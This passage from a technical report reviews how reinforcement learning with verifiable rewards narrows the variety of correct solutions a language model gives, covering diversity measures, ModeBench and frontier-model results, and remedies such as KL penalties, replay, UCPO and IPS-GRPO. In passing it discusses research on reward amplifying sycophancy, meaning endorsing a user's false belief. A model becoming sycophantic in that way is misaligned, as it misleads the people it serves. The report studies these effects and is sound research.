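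The order of the two policies in the KL divergence matters when a solution disappears. KL(π‖π₀) averages over answers from the trained policy, which no longer gives the lost solution. If a solution had 1% of the probability on correct answers and training removed it without changing the proportions of the others, KL(π‖π₀) among correct answers would be only 0.01 nats, while KL(π₀‖π) would be infinite. KL(π₀‖π) is therefore better for detecting lost solutions, although a finite sample can rarely distinguish a lost solution from a very rare one.

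The split also needs rewards with few possible values. A reward model gives nearly every answer its own score, so each class contains one answer and the second term, which measures drift, is zero however training changed the policy. The same paper suggests using a threshold to sort such scores into two classes. Any shift from lower to higher scores on one side of the threshold is then counted as drift, even though the reward caused it. On a prompt without a reward, all answers form one class and the whole divergence is drift.

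Researchers can estimate a language model's total divergence by sampling answers from the trained model, computing each answer's log-probability under the original and trained models, and averaging the differences. Subtracting the between-class term, which can be calculated from the two models' accuracies alone, leaves the within-class term. This term includes changes in wording, layout and length, because two phrasings of the same proof are different answers with the same reward. Researchers can then separate changes in phrasing from changes in the choice of solution by applying the identity again within each class, grouping answers by solution mode.

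### Counting correct solutions

Most studies count solution modes instead of estimating the KL split. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) defines the common measures in terms of P, the probability that an answer is correct, and q_c, the share of that probability that belongs to mode c.

pass@K = 1 − (1 − P)^K

distinct@K = Σ [ 1 − (1 − P·q_c)^K ]

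PCMD = 1 − Σ q_c²

Pass@K is defined as before, and distinct@K is the expected number of different correct modes among K answers. Pairwise correct-mode diversity (PCMD) is the chance that two correct answers belong to different modes. The paper converts PCMD into an effective number of modes, 1/(1 − PCMD), which is the number of equally likely modes that would give the same PCMD.

The table applies these measures to the running example, with A and B as separate modes. The middle column is the reward-tilted reference with the same accuracy as the trained policy, so it contains no drift.

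| Measure | Reference | Tilted, same accuracy | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of A, B, C | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.594, 0.356, 0.05 | 0.75, 0.20, 0.05 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| KL from reference | 0 | 0.094 | 0.154 |
| KL within classes | 0 | 0 | 0.060 |
| PCMD | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.332 |
| Effective modes | 1.88 | 1.88 | 1.50 |
| Pass@2 | 0.960 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Distinct@2 | 1.26 | 1.42 | 1.30 |
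| Distinct@8 | 1.94 | 1.97 | 1.83 |
| Entropy over answers | 1.03 | 0.83 | 0.69 |

On a single prompt, pass@K depends only on accuracy, so it doesn't change when probability shifts between correct answers A and B. A fall in pass@K at large K means that the total probability of correct answers fell on some prompts. Drift may or may not have caused this, though researchers often interpret it as a loss of diversity.

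Distinct@K depends on both accuracy and variety. In the tilted column, distinct@2 rises from 1.26 to 1.42 only because more of the answers are correct. It also rises for the trained policy, to 1.30, although B has lost a third of its probability. With three attempts, the same policy's score falls from 1.53 to 1.47, so the choice of K can change the conclusion. d'Aliberti and colleagues also report distinct@K minus pass@K, the expected number of modes beyond the first, and warn that it still depends on accuracy. In the example, this difference for K = 2 is 0.30 both before and after training, so it shows no loss.

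PCMD removes this dependence, but it does not depend on which mode has which share. If the odds of A to B went from 5:3 to 3:5, PCMD would stay at 0.469 while the KL among correct answers rose to 0.13 nats. Drift towards an even split raises PCMD. Squaring the shares also gives rare modes little weight, so a policy can lose many of them with little change in PCMD.

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) defines the effective number of modes as the exponential of the entropy of the q_c, which gives rare modes more weight than the other definition does. In the example, this number falls from 1.94 to 1.67, while the other definition gives a fall from 1.88 to 1.50, so numbers from the two papers are not directly comparable. Yu and colleagues report retention, the ratio of the final number to the initial one, which is 86% in the example. Retention means little without the starting value,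 because the effective number of modes cannot fall below one. A reference policy with 1.2 effective modes would still have 83% retention after complete collapse.

### Entropy

Training software usually logs token entropy, the entropy of the model's next-token distribution averaged over the positions in its answers. This takes little extra computation because the model already computes these distributions, but it is a poor measure of drift because the choice of a solution may depend on very few tokens.

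Suppose an answer has 100 tokens, and the first determines whether the model gives solution A or B, at odds of 5:3. That choice has an entropy of 0.66 nats. If the other 99 tokens are choices of wording with 0.30 nats each, the average is 0.304 nats per token. If the model stops giving B, the average falls by 2%, to 0.297. If the wording also becomes slightly more varied, at 0.31 nats per token, the average rises to 0.307 even though the model now gives only one solution.

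*DyJR* (2026) also notes that token entropy cannot distinguish differences in solution method from differences in wording. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) gives some support for the example's proportions. In that paper, the highest-entropy tokens were mostly formatting symbols or ordinary terms such as "sqrt" and "times". Words that often mark a change of approach, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", were among the least probable tokens.

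Token entropy can also collapse while a measure of variety in reasoning strategies stays high, as happened in one experiment in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Yu and colleagues found a similar case when they compared six training methods on a three-billion-parameter model. Clip-Cov ended with one of the lowest token entropies but retained 96% of its effective modes. The two measures agreed for GTPO, another of the six, which drove token entropy close to zero and retained the fewest modes. Yu and colleagues' evidence about what token entropy misses is weaker than their argument, because they ran each method with one seed and did not measure variation in wording within a mode.

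Average token entropy also covers both correct and wrong answers. In all 12 checkpoints that Yu and colleagues compared, wrong answers had higher token entropy than correct ones. The difference persisted on questions with at least eight correct and eight wrong answers, and it was clear in 10 of the 12 checkpoints. A model can therefore lower its average token entropy just by making fewer mistakes.

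For the entropy of whole answers, they give an exact split that parallels the one for KL:

H(y) = H(reward) + P · H(y | correct) + (1 − P) · H(y | wrong).

In the running example, total entropy falls by 0.34 nats, of which 0.30 comes from the first term because the outcome has become more certain. The second term falls only from 0.53 to 0.49 because its weight P has risen, even though the conditional entropy among correct answers has fallen from 0.66 to 0.51. Researchers need to report this conditional entropy without the weight to show how much the distribution over correct answers has narrowed.

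Another formula in the paper uses the covariance between the tokens' log-probabilities and the changes in their logits to predict how a small update changes token entropy. It correctly predicted whether entropy rose or fell for 42 of 44 pairs of successive checkpoints. But the same change in entropy can come from fewer errors, more uniform wording or the loss of a correct solution, and the formula doesn't distinguish between these.

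### Predicting how a trait should change

Solution modes are of no help when the concern is a trait that cuts across solutions, such as a cheerful tone or agreement with the user. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an identity that predicts a trait's change from samples of the reference policy alone. Let g(y) be the strength of the trait in answer y, and let T be the reward-tilted reference, the optimum of the KL-penalised objective. Then

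E_T[g] − E₀[g] = Cov₀( g, exp(r/β) ) / Z,

where the subscript 0 marks averages and covariances under the reference policy. (The paper writes β for the inverse of the penalty coefficient.) The proof is short. By the definition of T, E_T[g] equals E₀[g·exp(r/β)]/Z, and Z equals E₀[exp(r/β)]. Subtracting E₀[g] and putting both terms over Z leaves the covariance in the numerator.

For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the predicted change becomes

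p · (1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where p is the trait's frequency in the reference policy, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) over the answers with and without it. Suppose that proof A uses induction and the other two answers don't, so p is 0.5. The tilted reference has an accuracy of 0.95 when β is about 0.64, which makes exp(1/β) equal to 4.75 and Z equal to 4. Then m₁ is 4.75, m₀ is 3.25, and the formula predicts a rise in induction from 0.50 to 0.594. The observed frequency is 0.75. The difference of 0.156 is drift.

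With right-or-wrong rewards, the trait's predicted frequency can be calculated without β. It is the trained policy's accuracy times the trait's frequency among the reference policy's correct answers, plus the trained policy's error rate times the trait's frequency among the reference policy's wrong answers. Here that is 0.95 × 0.625 + 0.05 × 0 ≈ 0.594.

Shapira and colleagues use the identity to explain how reward increases sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false belief. Subtracting the predicted change from the observed change therefore extends their result. They call the change that reward causes "behavioral drift", whereas this report uses "drift" for the rest of the change.

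The subtraction counts every error in the prediction as drift, and with real-valued rewards the prediction can be badly wrong. When β is small, a few answers with very high rewards dominate the average of exp(r/β). For example, suppose one reference answer in 1,000 has the trait and earns a reward 2 points above all the others. With β = 0.2, these answers would make up 96% of the tilted policy. A sample of 500 reference answers has a 61% chance of containing none of them, in which case the predicted change would be zero. The prediction also assumes that training reached the optimum. In a run without a KL penalty, researchers can choose the β that reproduces the final average reward, but a different function of the reward could give the same average and a different predicted change in the trait.

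Best-of-N sampling avoids some of these problems. It draws N answers from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest reward. If it breaks ties at random, two equally rewarded answers keep their original odds relative to each other, so the method samples from a reward-tilted reference without any training. In the running example, N = 2 gives probabilities of 0.60, 0.36 and 0.04. If a trait is more common in the trained model's answers than in best-of-N answers with the same distribution of rewards, it has drifted. The method needs a lot of compute when matching the trained model's rewards takes hundreds of samples per answer.

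Shapira and colleagues used best-of-N sampling to test the direction of their predictions. They divided prompts by whether a reward model, on average, scored agreeing with the user's false belief above correcting it. As N grew, agreement became more common on the first set of prompts and less common on the second. This confirms that selection follows the measured difference in reward, but it doesn't test whether training changes agreement by the predicted amount, which an estimate of drift would require.

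### Deciding which answers count as the same

Counting modes requires a rule for deciding when two answers are the same solution. ModeBench, a benchmark built by d'Aliberti and colleagues, has five kinds of task, and the program that checks each answer also identifies its mode.

| Task | Two correct answers share a mode if they have | Average known modes per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Colour a graph | the same colours | 6.3 |
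| Reach a target number by arithmetic | the same calculation, ignoring the order of terms | 4.5 |
| Write a function that returns a factor of each input | the same outputs on the test inputs | 229 |
| Solve an equation from a menu of steps | the same sequence of equations | 5.0 |
| Plan a meal under constraints | the same set of ingredients | 18.2 |

The averages are for the easiest of the benchmark's five levels, and the checker may accept solutions that are not on the list. The rule makes grouping easy and repeatable, but other rules are possible. Under this one, two programs that compute the same factors by different methods count as one solution. The researchers repeated their analysis with coarser rules, and most effects persisted, though the function-writing task was more sensitive to the choice of rule than the others. In a test on database queries, *DyJR* instead constructs families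 of solutions and gives each an identifying prefix, which makes them easy to count.

Open-ended reasoning has no such label, so Yu and colleagues grouped mathematical answers by their core strategy with a fixed automatic procedure and had people audit the groups. They also used a judge model to exclude answers that reach the right result through invalid steps. A program that checks only the final result gives these answers the same reward as valid ones. Without the exclusion, a shift from flawed derivations to sound ones would count as drift among rewarded answers, although most developers would welcome it.

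Errors in grouping make drift look smaller. If a judge puts 10% of the answers in the running example into the wrong mode, PCMD appears to fall from 0.480 to 0.393, when it actually falls from 0.469 to 0.332. At the same error rate, a completely collapsed policy would appear to have a PCMD of 0.18.

### Sampling error and repeated runs

d'Aliberti and colleagues estimate PCMD from the number n_m of correct answers in each mode and their total n₊:

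1 − Σ n_m(n_m − 1) / ( n₊(n₊ − 1) ).

This is the share of pairs of correct answers that differ in mode. If eight samples contain five As, two Bs and one C, n₊ is 7 and the estimate is 1 − (20 + 2)/42, or 0.476. Inserting the observed shares directly into 1 − Σ q_c² is simpler but gives 0.408. On average, this simpler estimate equals PCMD multiplied by 1 − 1/n₊, so it is too low by a half with two correct answers and by an eighth with eight. A model that learned to answer correctly more often would then seem to become more diverse even if its correct solutions kept the same proportions.

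One prompt is too few to measure the drift reliably. With eight correct answers from the trained policy in the example, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.18 around the true value of 0.33. The fall from 0.469 to 0.332 is smaller than the combined error of the two estimates. Using 128 similar prompts would reduce that error to about one-seventh of the fall.

Estimating KL divergence requires even larger samples. If researchers estimate the shares of two modes from eight correct answers per model, the estimated divergence averages roughly 0.12 nats, twice the drift in the example, even when the odds have not changed. With 256 correct answers per model, this bias falls to about 0.004 nats.

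Differences in which prompts enter the average can also distort a comparison. PCMD requires at least two correct answers, so a hard prompt may have a PCMD value after training but not before. d'Aliberti and colleagues require at least 20 usable prompts on each side of a training comparison. They warn that in most of their comparisons each side uses its own set of prompts, so a difference may partly reflect which prompts qualified. For two of the tasks, they repeated the evaluation with 64 new answers per prompt and kept only prompts that qualified on both sides, which removes the problem but excludes the hardest prompts.

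Researchers have to repeat the training because more samples from one trained model cannot show how another run would have turned out. In the function-writing task, two baseline runs that differed only in their random seed reached pass@8 scores of 0.172 and 1.000, so their mean of 0.586 is far from both. d'Aliberti and colleagues used five seeds in their main comparisons. A 95% confidence interval for the mean of five runs extends about 1.2 standard deviations of the runs in each direction, so the comparisons can detect only effects that are fairly consistent across runs.

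Researchers should compute PCMD for each run before averaging. If half the runs collapse to A and half to B, pooling their answers gives an even split and hides the collapses. The change in the log-odds of A to B is also worth reporting. Its mean across runs shows whether training systematically favours one solution, and its spread shows how much the change varies by chance from run to run.

### Control runs

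The measures above estimate how much drift occurred. Control runs, which repeat the training with an uninformative reward, help to find its cause.

Training with the same reward for every answer shows whether other parts of the recipe change the policy. In GRPO, the reward term then produces no update, so any change must come from elsewhere, such as an entropy bonus or a coding error. In an algorithm without a baseline, sampling noise also moves the policy.

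A random reward, as used by Shao et al. and Oertell et al., keeps the reward term active, and repeated runs help separate noise from a consistent bias. But a random reward doesn't reproduce the feedback between two correct answers, which requires a positive average advantage for both. Subtracting the drift in a random-reward run from the drift in a normal run therefore leaves mostly drift from this feedback and from overlap with wrong answers, rather than the part that the reward justifies.

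Coin flips can also make the control noisier than the run it should match. d'Aliberti and colleagues trained a small model with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and recorded how often a group of 16 answers contained both right and wrong ones. The share ranged from 1.5% in the function-writing task to 36.4% in the equation task. The reward term produced no update from the other groups, whose answers were all right or all wrong. With fair coin flips, practically every group of 16 contains both rewards, so the reward term would produce updates from about 3 to 67 times as many groups in the control. Shuffling the true rewards among the answers in each group would match the run better, because each group would keep its number of rewarded answers and lose only the link between reward and correctness.

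### Comparing checkpoints token by token

Finally, researchers can compare the two models' next-token distributions directly. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the original and trained models' distributions at every position in text written by models after reinforcement learning. This divergence is the average of the two distributions' KL divergences from their midpoint. It has the same value whichever model comes first, and it cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69.

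For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics, the divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions after training with one recipe, DAPO, and at more than 98% with another, SimpleRL. The policy's choice of solutions may still have changed considerably. If one token decided between A, B and C in the running example, the whole change from the reference to the trained policy would give that token a divergence of only 0.04. This is below the threshold of 0.1 that Meng and colleagues use in their analysis of entropy to count a token as highly divergent.

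Small changes also add up over a long answer. *Sparse but Critical* proves in an appendix that the KL divergence between two models' complete answers is the sum of the expected KL divergences at each position. An average of 0.001 nats per token therefore adds up to 1 nat over 1,000 tokens, more than six times the total in the running example.

To find out which changes matter, Meng and colleagues swapped tokens between the models at positions where their predictions diverged strongly. When the original model wrote most of each answer and the SimpleRL model chose fewer than 4% of the tokens, accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from about 8% to about 25%, the level of the SimpleRL model. In the reverse test, letting the original model choose about 5% of the tokens removed the gain.

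These swaps identify changes that the reward could have favoured, because accuracy depends on them. To find drift, researchers would also have to record the solution mode of each mixed answer and look for swaps that change the mode but not the accuracy. They would need text from the original model too, because if training has made a solution rare, the trained model's own answers contain few of the positions where the two models would differ over that solution.

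## How far does it go among correct answers, and what reduces it?

On tasks where a program can count the correct solutions, reinforcement learning usually makes a model use fewer of them. The clearest evidence comes from ModeBench, the benchmark whose checker identifies the solution mode of each correct answer. Other studies find that training lets a model solve more problems when given many attempts, which can happen even while its solutions to each problem become less varied. Several methods reduce this loss of variety, but they target different distributions over the correct answers.

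### Results on ModeBench

d'Aliberti and colleagues trained three small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Falcon3-1B and Qwen2.5-3B, separately on each of the five tasks. Each task had 384 training prompts and 128 test prompts. A run made eight passes through the training prompts and drew 16 answers per prompt each time, without a KL penalty. Each batch supported a single update, so clipping never took effect. The researchers used five seeds and three objectives: GRPO, Dr. GRPO and MaxRL, which gives more weight to hard prompts.

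Training Qwen2.5-3B with each of the three objectives on each of the five tasks lowered PCMD, the chance that two correct answers use different solution modes, in 14 of 15 comparisons. The comparisons share five tasks and one starting model, so they are weaker evidence than 15 independent results would be. The largest drop was in the Python task, where the model writes a function that returns a factor of each input. Qwen2.5-3B solved 73 of the 128 test prompts in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 after training with Dr. GRPO.

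Under GRPO and Dr. GRPO, average PCMD fell by 51–65% in the two larger models and by about 99% in the smallest. The share of correct answers rose for every model and task under Dr. GRPO. On graph colouring and meal planning, PCMD also fell in all 30 Dr. GRPO runs when the researchers compared the same prompts before and after training, so a change in which prompts qualified cannot explain the falls on those two tasks. These falls are drift because the checker gives every correct answer the same reward.

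Feedback between two correct answers to the same prompt cannot be the whole cause. The test prompts were not in the training set, so the change must have reached them through the network's shared weights. Each training prompt also received only eight groups of samples, which is very few for the exact softmax gradient to remove nearly all variety.

In the Python runs of the smallest model, the eight answers to a prompt were identical by the end of training with Dr. GRPO. Sixteen runs with various training settings all finished with a pass@8 between 0.172 and 0.174, or about 22 of the 128 prompts, which suggests that they settled on the same simple program for every prompt. The one baseline run that solved every prompt may also have used a single program for all of them. The inputs at the easiest level are at most 96, and every composite number up to 96 is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, so a program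 that tries these four numbers in turn solves every prompt. If so, the model lost variety because it found a general method, which many developers would welcome.

Changing the sampling temperature after training does little to restore the lost modes. If a single choice separates two answers, a temperature of T raises the odds between them to the power 1/T, so odds of 10,000:1 are still 100:1 at a temperature of 2. d'Aliberti and colleagues tried six temperatures between 0.5 and 2.0 on the smallest model after Dr. GRPO, and the highest PCMD on graph colouring was 0.021.

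### Concentration in frontier models

d'Aliberti and colleagues also collected eight answers per prompt from seven large hosted models on the three easiest levels of the benchmark. The table's first two columns average the 13 combinations of task and level that they could measure for every model. The other columns leave out the Python task.

| Model | PCMD | Effective modes | Modes in 8 answers, level 1 | Modes in 8 answers, level 3 | Pass@8, level 3 |
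|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.320 | 1.47 | 2.16 | 1.75 | 99.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.302 | 1.43 | 2.26 | 1.79 | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.264 | 1.36 | 2.00 | 1.62 | 99.4% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.239 | 1.31 | 2.12 | 1.68 | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.226 | 1.29 | 1.90 | 1.54 | 99.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.215 | 1.27 | 1.70 | 1.56 | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.142 | 1.17 | 1.42 | 1.35 | 99.8% |

These models solve nearly every problem but tend to give the same solution each time. On graph colouring at level 3, all 1,024 answers from GPT-5.6 Sol were correct, and 95.1% of pairs of answers to the same prompt gave the same colouring. Choosing uniformly at random among the valid colourings would produce a match in about 19% of pairs. Drawing 512 answers per prompt added little variety. On the Python task at level 3, those answers contained an average of 1.34 solution modes out of about 355.

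These figures show concentration, but measuring drift would require testing the same models before reinforcement learning, and the evaluation includes no earlier checkpoints. A model could already have favoured one solution after pre-training or after learning from written demonstrations.

The figures also depend on the reasoning setting and the prompt. With explicit reasoning switched off, PCMD rose from 0.154 to 0.364 for Grok 4.3 and from 0.293 to 0.426 for Kimi K3, but fell from 0.226 to 0.145 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that searches systematically before it answers may report whichever solution it finds first, which would make its answers alike without any change in training. The equation-solving prompts at the harder levels contained guidance on the order of operations. Removing it added about 0.9 modes per eight correct answers for GPT-5.6 Sol at both levels tested.

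Different models often converge on different solutions. For each of the 21 pairs of models, four answers from each model contained 0.12 to 0.27 more modes than eight answers from one of them did on average. A user who wants alternatives can therefore get some by asking a second model.

### Training that keeps or widens coverage

Coverage is the share of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts, measured by pass@k with a large k. Several studies find that reinforcement learning lowers coverage, but Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, found that the effect depends on the training that comes before it. They pre-trained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved checkpoints along the way. They applied GRPO directly to some copies of these checkpoints, and to others after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns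 to reproduce worked solutions.

Reinforcement learning without prior supervised fine-tuning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. At a checkpoint that had seen 4 billion tokens, pass@1 rose from about 2% to about 18%. When supervised fine-tuning came first, reinforcement learning still raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning itself, limits exploration.

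Another reading is that the two routes differ mainly in where reinforcement learning starts. From about 10 billion tokens, both ended with similar pass@32. Supervised fine-tuning had already raised coverage before reinforcement learning began, so there was less to gain and more to lose. Direct training started from models that could not reliably follow the question format without examples, and learning the format alone would raise pass@32. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some seeds also failed to improve and the reported figures exclude them, so the early results look better than a typical run would.

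This doesn't contradict ModeBench, because coverage and variety are different measures. In the harder version of the running example, A, B and C start with probabilities of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.92. Following the exact softmax gradient until C has a probability of 0.04 raises pass@32 from 0.93 to almost 1, while PCMD falls from 0.47 to 0.17. The model solves the problem more reliably, but the second solution has a much smaller share of the probability on correct answers. Measuring PCMD along both of Bansal and colleagues' routes would show whether direct training avoids drift or only masks it with higher accuracy.

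*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports wider coverage with a modified objective, MaxRL, which divides each advantage by the group's average reward. GRPO instead divides it by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one answer in a group of 16 is correct, its advantage is 3.9 under GRPO and 15 under MaxRL.

The change affects how much each prompt contributes to training. If p is the chance of a correct answer, the exact gradient of p gets these weights, where N is the number of samples:

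GRPO: 1/√( p(1 − p) )

MaxRL: ( 1 − (1 − p)^(N−1) ) / p

With 16 samples, GRPO gives a weight of about 10 both to prompts the model solves 1% of the time and to prompts it solves 99% of the time. MaxRL gives them weights of about 14 and 1, respectively. GRPO therefore continues to give substantial weight to prompts where accuracy can barely improve but drift can continue.

The main test used Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, each trained for 1,000 steps on about 50,000 maths problems. In seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark, MaxRL had higher pass@k than both the starting model and the GRPO-trained model. GRPO lost coverage at large k. This loss counts against the idea that supervised fine-tuning is the cause, since neither model had been through a separate fine-tuning stage. However, their pre-training data may have included worked solutions that had a similar effect.

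Longer training widened the difference between the objectives. In the same study, a 360-million-parameter model was trained on GSM8K for up to 50 passes through the data. GRPO reached its best pass@1 after about 10 passes and lost much of its coverage as training continued. MaxRL learned more slowly at first, overtook GRPO after about 30 passes and kept its pass@k above the starting model's for much of the run. A long run therefore does not by itself determine whether coverage grows or shrinks. MaxRL currently works only with right-or-wrong rewards.

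MaxRL reduces the loss of solvable problems, but it does not preserve the odds between correct answers. d'Aliberti and colleagues prove that, for a single prompt with separate logits, its average update points in the same direction as that of Dr. GRPO and differs only in size. The odds of A to B therefore follow the same path at a different speed. MaxRL was also one of the three objectives in the 15 ModeBench comparisons, so PCMD fell with MaxRL in at least four of the five tasks.

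Other differences between the studies may also matter. ModeBench requires only a final answer, which in the meal-planning task is six digits, so a few tokens determine the solution. A long derivation can vary in many more places. d'Aliberti and colleagues also updated the model after every prompt, while the Qwen3 runs combined 256 prompts in each batch. Updates from a single prompt are noisier, and sampling noise pushes policies towards one answer. Consistent with this, training the smallest model at a quarter of the standard learning rate left it with more variety on graph colouring and meal planning and with higher pass@8, although a lower learning rate also means less total change.

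### Keeping the old odds

Some remedies are meant to keep the odds between correct answers fixed. The KL penalty is one of them, because the optimal policy under the penalty has the same odds between correct answers as the reference policy.

d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with six values of β from 0.001 to 0.3. The results at 0.3 depended heavily on the task. In meal planning, PCMD ended at 0.931, close to the starting value of 0.91, and pass@8 was 0.825. In equation solving, PCMD was only 0.099 and pass@8 was 0.207, compared with 0.816 for a version of Dr. GRPO that replays old solutions.

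The penalty reduces accuracy because it limits how far training can raise the odds of a correct answer. With β = 0.3, the odds at the optimum are at most exp(1/0.3), or about 28, times their starting value. A prompt that starts with 5% correct answers can reach 60%, but one that starts with 1% can reach only 22%. A smaller β raises this limit but weakens the pull towards the reference odds. The method also has to store a second copy of the model, which took 1 to 6 gigabytes for the three models in the study, and run it throughout training.

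*LAD* (Li and Li, 2026) uses the previous policy as the standard instead of the original one. Lochab and colleagues describe the method as replacing the expected advantage with an f-divergence objective that preserves the previous policy's proportions among correct answers. An f-divergence, such as the KL divergence, measures the difference between two distributions.

The simplest rule with this property reweights the previous policy by a function of the advantage alone, so the probabilities of A and B grow by the same factor. Because the reference is updated along with the policy, repeated updates can raise accuracy without the ceiling that a fixed reference imposes. But the rule does not return the policy to its earlier probabilities after an error. If limited samples or shared weights raise the odds of A relative to B by 1% in each of 100 updates, the odds end up 2.7 times as high as they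 started.

### Making correct answers equally likely

Uniform-Correct Policy Optimisation (UCPO), the method that Lochab and colleagues propose, aims for an even split. For each prompt, it maximises

ln P − τ · KL(u‖q),

where P is the probability of a correct answer, q is the policy's distribution over correct answers, u is the uniform one and τ sets the strength of the penalty. An entropy bonus would be a simpler way to encourage variety, and a small enough bonus has the same optimum. In their experiments, however, the entropy bonus lowered the variety of equations in correct answers.

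In practice, UCPO leaves the total advantage of the correct answers in a group unchanged and divides it differently. The share of correct sample i, out of n, is

wᵢ = (1 − τ)/n + τ · vᵢ / Σ vⱼ, with vᵢ = 1/π(yᵢ).

Suppose a group in the running example contains three As, one B and one C. GRPO gives each of the four correct samples an advantage of 0.5. With τ = 0.2, UCPO gives 0.486 to each A and 0.543 to the B.

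This correction is weaker in practice than under the exact gradient of the objective. With a separate logit for each answer and enough samples, the part of the update weighted by vᵢ raises the logits of A and B by the same amount on average. The rest still raises A's logit more, so the gap between them grows at 1 − τ times the GRPO rate. For any τ below 1, the update slows drift but does not reverse it. The exact gradient would start to close the gap once accuracy exceeded 1 − τ, but the practical update doesn't because it scales the correction by GRPO's advantage, which shrinks to zero as errors disappear.

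Lochab and colleagues compared UCPO with GRPO on five maths benchmarks:

| Model | Pass@1, GRPO → UCPO | Pass@64, GRPO → UCPO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.75% → 39.71% | 74.81% → 78.27% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.38% → 47.62% | 79.69% → 83.30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.05% → 33.94% | 68.37% → 73.19% |

Coverage improved for all three models with almost no extra computation, though the smallest model's pass@1 fell by two points. The largest gain the paper highlights, 10 points on the 2024 AIME competition, is three more problems out of 30. The share of equations unique to one correct answer rose from 0.182 to 0.215 on average. An even split does not by itself change pass@64 on a prompt, so the gain in coverage must come indirectly, perhaps because less common approaches learned on one problem help with others.

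UCPO was much less effective on ModeBench. With τ = 0.2, it raised the smallest model's average PCMD by at most 0.02 over Dr. GRPO. d'Aliberti and colleagues did not tune the competing methods for the benchmark, so a larger τ might have done better. GAPO, a method by Anschel and colleagues that weights correct answers by how common their solution mode is in the group, raised PCMD by 0.225. GAPO has an advantage here because it uses the checker to identify which answers share a mode, while UCPO uses the probabilities of individual texts.

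Replay also uses the checker's labels, but it keeps solutions that the model no longer samples. d'Aliberti and colleagues store the first correct answer found for each mode of a training prompt, up to 16 modes. At every update, the algorithm takes one prompt's store and adds the loss

−(1/k) · Σ ln π(e|x) / |e|,

where x is the prompt, e runs over its k stored answers and |e| is an answer's length in tokens. A mode that the model found once counts as much as one it found a hundred times.

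With separate logits and replay strength λ, the loss changes the logit of a stored answer at the rate λ(1/k − π). This stays positive as the answer's probability approaches zero, whereas the ordinary update disappears. In the running example, with A and B both stored, the difference between their logits changes at the rate

(α − λ) · ( π(A) − π(B) ),

where α is the advantage of a correct answer, which equals the error rate. The gap widens while the error rate is above λ and closes once it is below. Replay can therefore restore an even split late in training, after some initial drift.

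The table gives the gains from adding replay, averaged over the ModeBench tasks.

| Model | Pass@8, over Dr. GRPO | PCMD, over Dr. GRPO | Pass@8, over MaxRL | PCMD, over MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +0.337 | +0.294 | +0.307 | +0.300 |
| Falcon3-1B | +0.442 | +0.271 | +0.133 | +0.049 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.279 | +0.134 | +0.154 | +0.088 |

The gains in accuracy are surprisingly large for a method meant to preserve variety, partly because some runs without replay did very badly, such as the Python runs that solved only 22 prompts. In those runs, almost every group was entirely right or entirely wrong and so produced no update, while replay always supplied one. Giving the runs without replay 50% more samples, through longer training or larger groups, did not close the gap.

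An experiment with one stored answer per prompt separates the effect of rehearsing any past success from the effect of balancing the modes. In the smallest model, PCMD was 0.004 without replay, 0.218 with one stored answer and 0.372 with all the stored modes. More than half of the gain in variety therefore came from rehearsal, which probably kept the whole policy from narrowing to a single output, and the rest came from balancing.

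Replay added only 1.1% to total running time for the smallest model, and the stores took up less than half a megabyte. But it cannot preserve a mode the model never samples, and it needs a rule for telling modes apart. If the checker uses only the final answer, each problem has one mode and there is nothing to balance. On AMC, the set of competition problems, replay still raised pass@32 from 0.767 under Dr. GRPO to 0.850, although MaxRL reached 0.850 without replay. Replay also does not guarantee variety. In one pair of Qwen2.5-7B runs on equation solving, pass@8 fell to zero under MaxRL and reached 0.744 with replay, but PCMD with replay was only 0.017.

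### Making probability proportional to reward

Inverse probability scaling aims to make an answer's probability proportional to its reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes it as a modification of GRPO called IPS-GRPO. Before computing advantages, the algorithm divides each reward by the share of the group that gave the same outcome:

r̃ = r / max( p̂, ε ).

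Here p̂ is that share, and the small number ε limits how far a rare outcome's reward can grow. With exact probabilities and separate logits, each logit then changes at the rate

r(y) − π(y) · Σ r(k).

In the running example, the rates for A, B and C are 0, +0.4 and −0.4. B's probability rises relative to A's until both are 0.5. Unlike UCPO's practical update, the correction continues when every answer in a group is correct. A group with eight As and two Bs has scaled rewards of 1.25 for each A and 5 for each B, so the next update still favours B.

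The main test used HypoSpace, a benchmark of problems whose valid answers are all known. The benchmark measures the share of those answers that appears among a model's samples.

| Task | GRPO | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Find causal graphs consistent with experiments | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Reconstruct three-dimensional structures from a top view | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Find logical rules consistent with observations | 9.5% | 60.7% |

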